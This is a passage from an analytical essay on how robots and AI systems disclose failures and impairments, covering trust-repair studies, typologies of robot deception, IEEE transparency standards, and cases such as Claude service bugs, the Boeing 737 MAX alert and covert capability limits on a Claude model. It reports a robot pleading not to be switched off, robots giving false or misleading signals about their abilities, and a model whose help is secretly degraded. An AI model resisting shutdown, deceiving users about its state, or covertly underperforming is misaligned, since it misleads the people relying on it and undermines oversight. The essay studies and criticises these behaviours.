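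The individual questionnaire items are more informative than the total. After the failed delivery, the rating for whether the robot met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41. The apology raised ratings of the robot's warmth and communication to the high 70s, above where they had started, but ratings of its competence recovered only to the low 60s. Participants apparently liked the robot again without fully believing that it could do the job. Their doubt was fairly well calibrated, because an apology isn't evidence of ability.

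Responses also varied between people. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes towards robots, trust fell further after the apology in the delivery task. Five people are too few to support a general conclusion, but designers shouldn't assume that an apology is harmless.

### Explanations that give a reason

Unlike an apology, an explanation can include information about what the robot will be able to do next time. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) studied explanations with 162 online participants, who read stories about a household robot that couldn't do what someone had asked. Each participant read four versions of one of six stories. In one version, the robot did nothing and explained nothing. In the other three, it took an alternative action and stated either the type of problem, the reason for the problem, or the reasons for both the problem and the alternative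 action.

Trust and satisfaction were significantly higher when the robot acted and explained than when it did nothing, and higher still when it gave reasons. The share of responses that called its action appropriate rose from 47.5 percent when it named only the type of problem to 67.9 percent when it gave a reason for the problem and 76.5 percent when it gave both reasons. The action was the same in all three versions, so fuller explanations made it seem more appropriate. But every explanation came with an alternative action, so the online study can't show the effect of an explanation alone.

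The story closest to an impairment involved a robot that was physically unable to walk the dogs and opened the back door for them instead. About 65 percent of participants thought this was inappropriate, mainly because the dogs could escape and strangers could get in. Lee and colleagues then interviewed 24 people about staged incidents with a real robot. Of the eight who dealt with safety risks, seven called the risks severe and five said the robot should not improvise a solution. One of them wanted it to "just" stop before something bad happened. These responses suggest that an impaired robot should stop and ask rather than silently compensate, at least when a wrong guess could hurt someone.

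In each of these stories, the robot either had limits from the beginning or had received vague or conflicting instructions. None involved a robot that had lost an ability. People might be less forgiving if the robot had walked the dogs every day for a year and then could no longer do it.

When a robot explains a failure to get help, it would be more useful to measure whether the person can then fix the problem than whether they trust the robot. *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) cites 2021 research by Devleena Das and colleagues, in which people were best at identifying a failure and its solution when the explanation included the context of the failed action and the history of the actions before it. It also cites a 2018 study by Filipa Correia and colleagues, in which a robot's justifications reduced the loss of trust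 when the failure had minor consequences.

Khanna and colleagues designed an experiment that repeats failures over four rounds. A Baxter robot fills a shelf with 16 objects, and nine of them cause scripted failures because they don't fit the gripper, weigh too much or belong on a shelf the arm can't reach. The explanations range from a shake of the head to a full account of what the robot can do, what it can't do, why, and how the person should help. For some participants, the explanations get shorter each round, on the theory that people who already know the problem need less detail. Designers face the same choice with an impaired robot that has the same trouble every day, since a full explanation every time could contribute to alarm fatigue. The team's results, published later in 2023, showed that people's success in resolving failures depended on both the type of failure and the level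 of explanation.

### Recovery without an explanation

A robot may be able to regain people's trust without saying anything. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed online participants videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. The participants didn't know that a person was controlling the arm remotely to stage each failure. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main tests in advance and analysed data from 326 participants.

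Before each of three videos, participants bet two dollars of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). Participants saw different first videos, and the table shows how the first video changed the average score.

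| What the robot did in the first video | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Put the bottle in the bin at once | – | +1.31 |

Physical failures seemed to do the most harm, but the evidence that the types of failure differed was weak after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.068, threshold 0.05). When the robot went on to succeed in the same video, participants' scores changed about as much as when it had never failed.

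Everyone then watched two more videos, both of successes. Afterwards, 95 percent chose the robot over the coin with a confidence of at least 3, although the robot never apologised or explained anything. People whose first video had shown only a failure still had a lower average score (3.88) than the rest (4.58). Participants had real money at stake only in their first three choices, so this last one was hypothetical.

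The result weakens the case for elaborate apologies, and the robot's words may have contributed less to the recovery in other experiments than it seems. But Violette and colleagues did not test an explanation, so one might still have helped. Participants also often misunderstood what had gone wrong. When asked whether the robot had physical difficulty moving the bottle, 29 percent answered incorrectly, mostly because they mistook freezing or choosing the wrong object for a physical problem. The robot's later successes restored their confidence but didn't correct this misunderstanding.

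Two successes in a row after a failure were enough to restore most participants' confidence, which matters for intermittent faults such as a loose connector. A damaged robot that succeeds two times out of three, independently each time, has a 44 percent chance of succeeding twice in a row after a failure. Betting on this robot rather than a coin would still be correct. But a dispatcher who needs a 90 percent chance of success before she lets it cross a road would be relying on it too much if two successes restored her confidence. A report about the connector could prevent that.

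### Gradual damage, long use and trained operators

No robot wore out during these experiments. The crater robot's driving ability stayed the same throughout, BERT2 dropped its egg as planned, and the bottle-moving arm had no faults. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast made before a long task can become outdated, and that their control proportion assumes the robot's ability stays constant.

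People could behave quite differently when damage is gradual. An operator who has watched a robot cross the same road 500 times has strong evidence that it can. If it reports that its chance of success has fallen to 80 percent, it will probably still succeed the next two times, and she may conclude that the report was wrong and ignore the next one. A participant who has worked with a robot on only four short tasks has no such history to weigh against its report. However, a long record of accurate reports could also make an operator more willing to believe an unwelcome one.

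Researchers could test how a robot's reports of its limits affect operators by giving them a robot whose brakes or sensors slowly degrade over several weeks and showing the reports to only half of them. They would need to record which trips the operators left to the robot and estimate how it would have done on the trips they took over. Without that estimate, researchers could count the failures that reports prevented but not the trips that operators took over needlessly.

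Most participants so far have been online workers or students, with little training and no responsibility for an expensive machine. Trained operators might be better at spotting a bad report, or more attached to their own routines. In one of the few relevant experiments, published in 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 instructor pilots in a simulator a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence, continually updated. The pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The study didn't test how operators respond when a machine slowly loses abilities they have depended on for years.

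## Who should be told, and the case for withholding

An operator who learns that a delivery robot's brake is worn can take the robot off the road. The customer waiting for the groceries and the pedestrian crossing in front of the robot also depend on that brake, but it is less obvious that anyone should tell them. The case for telling them has four premises:

1. People rely on the capability that a system appears to have.
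2. An impairment makes that reliance riskier.
3. The people who rely on the system can't see the impairment themselves.
4. Telling them lets them protect themselves at modest cost.

It concludes that whoever runs an impaired system should tell everyone who relies on it.

### Five impaired machines

For example, a hospital robot might bring meals and hold patients by the forearm while they stand up. Its grip used to withstand a pull of 20 kilos but now slips at 5. All four premises hold for a patient about to get out of bed. She leans on the robot because it held her yesterday, the worn gripper looks like a new one, and a warning that takes a few seconds could prevent a broken hip. The second premise fails for a nurse who only has the robot carry clean sheets, because a weak grip holds sheets just as well.

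A security robot patrols a car park at night, and its camera has failed. A woman takes the short way to her car because the robot is there. The first three premises hold for her, but thieves would also read a sign on the robot about the broken camera. The security firm can protect her without the sign by sending a guard. If it has no guard to send, it can message the people who work in the building without telling the general public.

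Suppose a military drone has lost its obstacle sensor, and an enemy pilot flies his own drone close to it, counting on both machines to swerve. All four premises hold for the pilot, yet hardly anyone would say that the operator of the faulty drone has to tell him about the fault. So the argument needs a fifth premise, that the operator owes the person protection. She owes it to the soldiers on her own side, whom she can tell over an encrypted link. She also owes it to nearby civilians, and if the fault endangers them, she should land the drone.

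An elderly man lives alone with a companion robot that calls for help when he falls. It used to miss one fall in 20 and now misses eight in 20. The news would frighten him, but if he can remember to wear an alarm pendant, the robot should tell him, because the distress would be modest and how to live with the risk is his decision. If he has dementia, he may be frightened again each time he is told and still forget the pendant. Telling him would then only do harm, so the robot should instead tell a relative or care service that can put the pendant on him.

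Withholding news of a robot's impairment from the person it looks after doesn't require lying. If they ask whether the robot will notice a fall, the answer "Not always, so please wear your pendant" is true and tells them what to do about it. Some would go further and allow a lie. In Technology and Society, the roboticist Ronald Arkin notes that Kant's ethics condemns lying outright, while an argument from consequences can favour deceiving a patient with dementia or a panicking person in a rescue. He leaves open whether that justifies giving robots the capacity to deceive.

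The last case is a pedestrian in front of a car with degraded braking. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 21 metres. If it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 31. A pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead relies on the car stopping in the shorter distance and can't see that it no longer can. A warning on the bonnet would hardly help her, because the car covers those 25 metres in 1.8 seconds. Driving at 39 km/h would help, because the impaired car could then stop within 21 metres and she could rely on it as she would on any other car.

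With the premises changed, the conclusion is that the operator of an impaired system should make sure that the people she has a duty to protect aren't harmed by relying on it. She has to tell them when only they can take the precaution, as with the patient who is about to stand up. In other cases, she may be able to remove the danger herself.

People arguably have a right to know about risks that others impose on them, even when they can't act at that moment. The pedestrian never agreed to share the road with a car that has weak brakes. She doesn't need to know about them while she is crossing, though, and a public record of how often autonomous cars drive with degraded brakes would serve her better, because she could use it to decide whether her city should allow them.

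### Objections, and a message for each audience

The security robot shows how reporting a fault can help someone exploit it. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this conflict between transparency and security in *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft transparency standard, and call a lack of transparency "often a first line of defence". The risk is a reason to choose carefully whom to tell and when, but it doesn't justify keeping the operator uninformed, and it ends when the fault is repaired. Once the camera works again, the firm can tell the owner of the car park how many hours it was out. Secrecy also protects little if an attacker can discover the fault by waving at the robot. A company that withholds information for security should be able to name who would exploit it and how, since security can also be an excuse for hiding an embarrassing fault.

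Telling everyone everything would also overload people, as too many alarms do in hospitals. The reporting rule already addresses this, because the loss a message would avert depends on who receives it. A nurse who learns that the robot's grip slips at 5 kilos will change what she does with a patient. She has no use for a message that its third wheel motor draws 8 percent more current than last month, though a technician may want it.

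A warning may also cause needless alarm, and a patient might then refuse help from a robot that is still safe for her. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that admitting limits does less harm than designers might fear. In the study, 120 people played guests in a restaurant where a humanoid robot seated them and took their orders, and data from 113 of them were analysed. The robot told one group at the start what it could do and that it might have trouble understanding them. With a second group, it explained misunderstandings after they happened, and with a third it only apologised.

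Participants who heard the explanation in advance enjoyed the first conversation more than those who got only apologies (3.93 against 3.34 on a five-point scale). Trust in the robot's performance did not differ significantly (4.83 against 4.59 on a seven-point scale). Reimann and colleagues also report that participants who heard the explanation were more willing to use the robot again, but the test value they give is too small to be significant in a study of this size. The robot's limits concerned speech and were not new, so people may react less calmly when a robot tells them that its grip is failing.

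A less obvious problem is that a report can reveal private information about the machine's user. If a care robot's lifting motor wears out in half the usual time, the maintenance record suggests that its owner can no longer stand up alone. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a fictional robot teddy bear whose explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. Usually the report can describe the machine and leave out the circumstances. For example, "lifting motor worn" is enough information to order a new motor.

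Deciding who should be told is harder when the evidence of a fault is a recording, as it may be with a camera. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero et al., 2024) describes a case in which iRobot tested new software on Roomba J7 vacuum cleaners in people's homes. The robots captured images of young children and of people on the toilet, contractors labelled the images, and some of the images leaked to social media groups. According to iRobot, the people in the images had consented through their user agreements. The company collected these images to develop software, but images that a robot sends for diagnosis could leak in the same way.

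All four objections weaken once the operator, the user and the bystander get different messages.

| System | Operator | User | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot | "Grip slips at 5 kg. Assign sheets only until the gripper is replaced." | "I can't hold you safely today. Please call the nurse." | No message. The robot keeps its arm folded. |
| Security robot | "Camera out since 02:10. Send a guard." | "A guard is covering the car park tonight." | No message. The guard is there. |
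| Companion robot | "Fall detection misses 8 falls in 20. Check that he wears his pendant." | "Please wear your pendant. I may not notice a fall." | No message. |
| Car | "Braking down to 4 m/s². Stay below 39 km/h in town and book a repair." | "This car is driving more slowly because its brakes are weak." | No message. The car slows down. |

The bystander column depends on operators acting on the reports they receive. If the security firm doesn't send the guard, the woman in the car park is unprotected and hasn't been told about the impairment.

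### Silence, misleading silence and false display

Withholding can take several forms. If the hospital robot is switched off in a cupboard, its silence about its weak grip misleads nobody. If it rolls up to the bed and holds out its arm without mentioning the grip, this is misleading silence, because the gesture suggests that the patient can rely on the arm. A false display is a signal that is itself untrue, such as a green "camera working" light on the security robot when the camera has failed. A machine can also display damage it doesn't have, as a plover does when it drags a healthy wing to lure a fox away from its nest.

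The line between misleading silence and deception depends on whether deception requires intent. The security robot's camera housing may keep turning after the camera fails because a separate motor turns it. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that people can be deceived without anyone intending it. They focus on the person left with the false belief and judge the deception by its harmful effects. On this view, the turning housing deceives the woman in the car park from the first minute.

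Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* sets a stricter test. A robot deceives people when it uses a signal in a way that violates what they normally expect of such a signal, and this serves some further end of the robot or of a third party. By this test, the turning housing would not be deceptive on the first night, when nobody knows about the fault, but it would become deceptive once the firm found out and left the robot on patrol to save the cost of a guard. The Sharkeys' definition is more useful for deciding whether to stop the robot, since the woman is equally exposed either way, while Danaher's is more useful for deciding whom to blame.

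### Hidden and superficial states

Danaher sorts robotic deception by what the signal is about:

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot might mislead a patient about his health to sell him treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has. In an example he takes from other researchers, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording.

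A robot that hides an impairment engages in both superficial state deception and hidden state deception. The turning camera suggests that the robot can still see when it can't, and the robot conceals its fault. The classification matters because Danaher considers hidden state deception the most worrying kind and thinks that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all.

Danaher's argument for the second claim starts from the fact that nobody can observe another person's feelings, so we judge them by behaviour. He argues that other evidence, such as whether a creature has a brain or is made of living tissue, shouldn't override behaviour that is consistent and complete. If a robot consistently acts as if it cares about someone, that person is therefore justified in treating the care as genuine. He calls this view ethical behaviourism. It is a claim about what evidence we should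 act on, not about what feelings are.

This argument doesn't excuse the security robot. Danaher says that painted-on eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see, and that one should check whether its gaze follows people or whether it can describe their clothes. The robot with the dead camera would fail such a check. The argument also depends on inner states being private, and eyesight isn't private in that sense, because a technician can test it by holding a test card in front of the camera.

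Danaher's case against hidden state deception relies on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship. Thick relations carry duties of loyalty, and breaking those duties is betrayal. Danaher argues that a company that sells a robot as a companion takes on these duties, while a self-driving car or a robot that makes coffee may remain in a thin relation with its users. He recommends asking whose purposes a robot's signals serve. If a company programs the companion robot not to report that its fall detection is failing, so that the man won't cancel his subscription, the robot's friendly manner serves the company against his interests.

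This explains why concealment by a companion seems especially bad, but not why it is wrong for a car to hide weak brakes, since the pedestrian at risk has no relationship with the car. Loyalty can also favour silence. Danaher expects that a loyal robot will sometimes mislead outsiders on its user's behalf. Suppose a woman asks her companion robot not to tell her son that its fall detection is failing, because he would move her into a care home. If she understands the risk, there is a good case for keeping her secret, because the risk is hers to take. If the failing part were the sensor that warns of a gas leak in a block of flats, her neighbours would share the risk, and loyalty to her wouldn't justify silence.

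### A survey on three kinds of deception

Rosero and colleagues tested how people judge Danaher's three kinds of robot deception. They recruited 507 people online and analysed answers from 498. Each person read one of three stories. In the external state story, a robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although he died three years ago. In the hidden state story, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly records video while the guest is there. In the superficial state story, a shop robot helps its colleague Anita carry a couch and complains that it will be "really sore tomorrow", though it can't feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and gets another worker to help.

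| Story | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband (external) | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Secret recording (hidden) | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Complaint of soreness (superficial) | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

All three approval ratings differed significantly. Participants rated the lie and the complaint as about equally deceptive but approved of only the lie. When Rosero and colleagues asked them to justify what the robot did, 58 percent gave one of the common justifications for the lie, mostly that it prevented harm, compared with 24 percent for the recording and 27 percent for the complaint. The researchers had expected more people to be unsure whether the complaint was deceptive, because ethicists disagree about it, but between 20 and 23 percent were unsure in every group.

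Participants were also asked whether anyone besides the robot had deceived people. About four in five said yes for the story about the recording, and most of them named the owner or manager of the property. For the other two stories, only about one in four or five named anyone else. An operator who hides a robot's fault should therefore not expect people to blame only the robot.

The survey used only one story for each kind of deception, so we can't tell whether participants were reacting to the kind of deception or to other details of the plot. Secret filming in a bedroom, for example, would offend people even if no robot were involved. The lie to Maria put her in no physical danger, so her story doesn't show that people would approve of telling her that a broken fall detector works. The complaint passed the robot's work on to another person, which Rosero and colleagues suggest as a reason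 for the disapproval. None of the stories involved a damaged robot. Only 60 to 72 percent of participants in each group clearly identified the behaviour that the researchers wanted them to judge.

### Wincing and limping

The robot in the shop said it was sore, though it was undamaged. A robot with a failing shoulder motor might say the same, or wince, and that would tell people something true. The face connected to the Hong Kong robot skin already changes expression when the skin is under harmful pressure.

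A person across the room who sees a robot flinch and pull back its right arm learns in about a second that something is wrong and roughly where, without needing to read a screen or share a language with the robot. A limp is visible from even farther away, and a child can understand it.

A limp may also be a direct effect of damage that nobody programmed as a signal. The legged robot that lost half of a leg segment, for example, veered to the right. If it had learned to walk smoothly again, bystanders would have lost this sign of damage while the leg was still short. Designers who smooth out a limp should therefore add another signal if the damage still matters, such as when the robot can no longer stop as quickly.

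The main objection to a wince is that it suggests a feeling the machine may lack. Danaher quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle's view that "simulated feeling is never feeling". Winfield and colleagues cite a British set of robotics principles under which designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users and should make it clear that a robot is a machine. A patient who believes that a hospital robot is in pain might let it keep hold of her arm to avoid upsetting it, when she should free herself and call the nurse.

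Designers who use Danaher's behaviourism to defend themselves against a charge of deception should also accept what it implies about how to treat the robot. If a robot winces whenever its shoulder overheats, protects that arm and stops wincing when the motor cools, its behaviour is consistent, and on Danaher's view the wince isn't deceptive merely because it comes from a robot. But the same view holds that people should, other things being equal, respond to the wince as if the pain were real. A hospital that wanted only a fast warning signal would then have a reason to spare the robot heavy work for the robot's own sake.

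Experiments show that people respond to a robot's distress, though the robots tested were not damaged. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2014) had participants order a small humanoid robot to knock over towers of cans, one of which it had just built. When the robot protested and acted distressed, participants were significantly less likely to make it finish and felt less comfortable giving the order. Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked people to switch off a similar robot, which begged 43 of them not to. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, and the others took about twice as long to switch it off as people who heard no plea.

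These displays changed how people treated the robot. That effect can conflict with a damage report, which is meant to change what people let the robot do to them. BERT2 put similar pressure on some participants when it asked for the job.

A robot can show what it can't do without suggesting that it suffers. Minae Kwon, Sandy Huang and Anca Dragan (2018) wrote software that makes a robot act out a task beyond its ability, such as lifting something too heavy. Its movements resemble a successful attempt as closely as its physical limits allow. In their user study, the movements conveyed both what the robot was trying to do and why it couldn't, and made people more willing to work with it in future. The hospital robot could close its gripper on a test weight, let it slip, and fold the arm away. It would still need words to tell people that its limit is 5 kilos, since a gesture can't convey the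 number.

### What IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7009 ask for

The engineering association IEEE has published voluntary standards on transparency and safe failure. A maker can ignore them unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

Winfield, Watson and colleagues published the final version of IEEE 7001, the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, in 2022. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that the standard has five levels for each of five audiences. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft's levels, where level 0 means no transparency.

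| Audience | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual, or an interactive guide | Answers to "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if…?" |
| Public and bystanders | The system identifies itself as a machine | Warnings and information about the data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | A description of the system and of how the maker tested it | A simulation model, source code and test materials |
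| Accident investigators | A recording of the surroundings, or a time-stamped log of sensors, commands and movements | A log of decisions and the reasons for them, with tools to read it |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment | Ethical governance and complete audit trails |

The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and meaningful to the person who receives it. False or deceptive information can't comply, so the definition rules out the green light on the robot with the dead camera.

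Misleading silence is harder to catch. The levels for users, as shortened in the paper, give people a manual to read and questions to ask, but don't require a robot to report changes unprompted. A patient could ask the hospital robot "what would you do if I fell?" and be told that it would hold her, if the answer wasn't linked to the gripper's current state. Only after she had fallen would the levels for investigators help, by preserving a good record of the slip.

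A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to call a system compliant without giving its level for each audience. They recommend choosing the levels by how much harm a failure could do. For a fictional hospital cleaning robot, they require lights and sounds that show bystanders what it is doing, and a log of its decisions that contains no personal data. They don't require it to answer questions, because it has few behaviours to explain.

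Fail-safe design matters most to people whom no message can reach in time, such as the pedestrian. IEEE 7009, the *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, sets out methods and tools for developing and using mechanisms that make these systems fail safely. It includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving a system that does badly (IEEE, 2024).

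The two standards complement each other, since the owner of a car that slows down by itself still needs a report to get the brakes repaired. A hospital that buys robots could write levels from both standards into the contract. If it wants a robot to report a weak grip before anyone asks, it should add that as a separate clause.

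## When the report has to come from the maker

A hospital's contract can require a robot to report a weak grip, but the robot can comply only if it can measure its grip. Often a system can't detect its own impairment. The cause may be in software it can't inspect, or its maker may have changed something without giving it a record of the change. In those cases, usually only the maker can report the impairment.

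A maker's obligations to people depend on what it knows. If nobody knows about an impairment, the maker can still look for one, investigate complaints and tell users what it finds. If the maker knows about an impairment that the system hasn't detected, the maker has to tell the people who rely on the lost capability, because the system can't. A maker that weakens a system on purpose knows about the loss before users do, so it can tell them in advance.

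### Three bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

From 5 August, Anthropic's software mistakenly sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The share rose after a routine change on 29 August in how the company distributed requests, and it reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some people got many poor answers while others noticed nothing.

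A misconfiguration on 25 August caused a different problem. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

An earlier workaround had hidden the remaining bug. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration, and they added the workaround. In August 2025, they corrected what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. But it had also been hiding a fault they didn't know about in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which now sometimes returned completely wrong results.

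Anthropic's tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When few requests were misrouted, the effect may also have been too small to detect easily. If a misrouted question is 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests lowers the average score by only 0.16 points. For a model that normally scores 70 percent, a tester would need about 330,000 questions for that drop to equal two standard deviations. If 16 percent of requests were misrouted, about 800 questions would be enough, but only if the test requests went through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

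Users' complaints eventually prompted the investigation. The early ones looked like normal variation in feedback, and when complaints spiked on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's routing change. Later complaints about another model, Opus 3, matched the symptoms of the token-selection bug, so the company undid the faulty change on that model too.

Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) described two of the bugs on 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began and a few days after the first fixes. It mentioned "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem, with the figures of 16 and 30 percent, followed on 17 September. Anthropic couldn't have described the bugs before it found them, but a maker can tell users about an investigation once complaints justify one. A programmer who knows about the investigation can check the model's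 code more carefully.

### The 737 MAX alert

An aircraft's angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor measures the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. The Boeing 737 MAX has two, and an "AOA disagree" alert should appear on the pilots' displays when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees. The alert couldn't appear on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. In a 2020 report prepared by its Democratic majority staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed how this happened.

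The alert was standard, while an indicator that displayed the angle was optional. In 2015, Boeing asked its supplier, Collins, to fix a problem that could make the alert appear when there was no valid sensor data. Collins changed the software to show the alert only if the indicator was also displayed, which disabled the alert on every aircraft without the indicator. Boeing tested and accepted the change, apparently without noticing this side effect.

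It found out in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | Boeing discovers the dead alert and reports it to Collins. An internal review finds no effect on safety. |
| October 2017 | A Boeing employee argues for a bulletin to tell pilots "what they may be missing". |
| November 2017 | Boeing confirms that the fix will wait until 2020. |
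| August 2018 | A flight manual that Boeing provides for Lion Air still describes a working alert. |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes, killing 189 people. Boeing has by now knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with dead alerts. |
| November 2018 | A Boeing bulletin lists the alert as available only "if AOA indicator option is installed". |

Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to the delay, but according to the committee, Boeing didn't inform the FAA itself until after the crash.

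The aircraft gave pilots no sign that the alert was missing. The absence of an alert normally meant that the sensors agreed, but on most aircraft the alert was disabled and would not appear even if they disagreed. A touch sensor with a cut wire creates the same ambiguity, though here the manual also told pilots to expect a warning.

Boeing argued that the alert gave only supplementary information and didn't call for any specific action, and the FAA agreed that it wasn't critical to safety. But Boeing acknowledged that the alert would help a crew understand the effects of an undetected sensor failure. Both fatal MAX crashes involved faulty angle-of-attack data. Indonesian investigators concluded that the missing alert had reduced the Lion Air crew's awareness of their situation, though this doesn't establish that a working alert would have prevented the crash. In a 2021 letter, leaders of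 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the alert as a matter of accountability and oversight, not safety. They quoted the FAA's former acting head, who had written that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design.

Even if Boeing was right about safety, that was a reason to delay the repair, but not to keep the fault from airlines. Sending the finished notice would have taken little effort. An airline that received it could have bought the indicator, warned its pilots not to rely on the alert, or challenged Boeing's view that losing the alert didn't matter.

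### Settings and a bug in Claude Code

Deliberate changes are harder to classify because the maker may not intend the loss they cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) attributes another wave of complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | In effect | Intended effect | Unintended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, with slightly lower intelligence | Many users disliked the trade |
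| Older reasoning deleted after an hour's inactivity | 26 March to 10 April | One deletion, to resume the session faster | A bug repeated the deletion every turn |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Less text | A 3 percent drop in one evaluation |

The change in effort was the only loss that Anthropic knowingly accepted. It explained the new default in a message inside the product, and users could switch back, so this wasn't an impairment in the sense of a loss outside the user's control. But most users kept the medium setting even after further notices, so the default largely determined how much reasoning they got.

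The instruction to write briefly was also deliberate, but several weeks of tests hadn't revealed the harm it did. Anthropic couldn't have reported harm it hadn't found, but it could have announced the instruction. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* wanted a notice whenever the company changes the model's standing instructions. With such a notice, a programmer whose results get worse on 16 April could see what else changed that day.

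The deletion bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing it, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it. When the company later asked its models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6, one of the two models it had affected, did not. Opus 4.7 found it by reading the code, not by noticing gaps in its own reasoning. InfoQ also reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and did less research first, which fits the causes Anthropic identified.

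Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Anthropic said in its post that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with its account that the models themselves hadn't changed, but the service subscribers were paying for did less reasoning by default.

Panin (2026) reports in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* that a consolidated class action in California alleges that Anthropic wrongfully degraded its paid plans between 4 March and 6 May 2026. That period ends 16 days after the date by which Anthropic says it had resolved all three problems. Panin, who runs an AI computing company and recommends that businesses run models on their own hardware, calls all three changes intentional, but Anthropic describes one of them, the repeated deletion, as a bug.

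### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that weakened its help with developing frontier language models, including building the infrastructure to train them. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage describing them in Anthropic's documentation, which the company has since rewritten. Users would not see these safeguards. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, or using a small set of additional trained parameters. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

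In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, as revised on 11 June, Anthropic says it restricted this work because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It also notes that its terms already prohibit using Claude to develop competing models. According to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic kept the safeguard hidden because it wanted to release the model quickly. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, with fewer false positives.

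Goldman (2026) collected the objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, considered it anti-science. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and further concentrate power.

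Howard's objection applies to visible limits as well. Hidden limits also leave the user unable to tell why an answer is bad. Suppose a model without any limits would answer 10 percent of a developer's questions about training infrastructure poorly, and hidden limits spoil its answers to another 5 percent. About a third of her poor answers then come from the limits, and she doesn't know which. She may abandon a good idea or spend days looking for an error in her own code. If the model openly refuses, she can take the question elsewhere.

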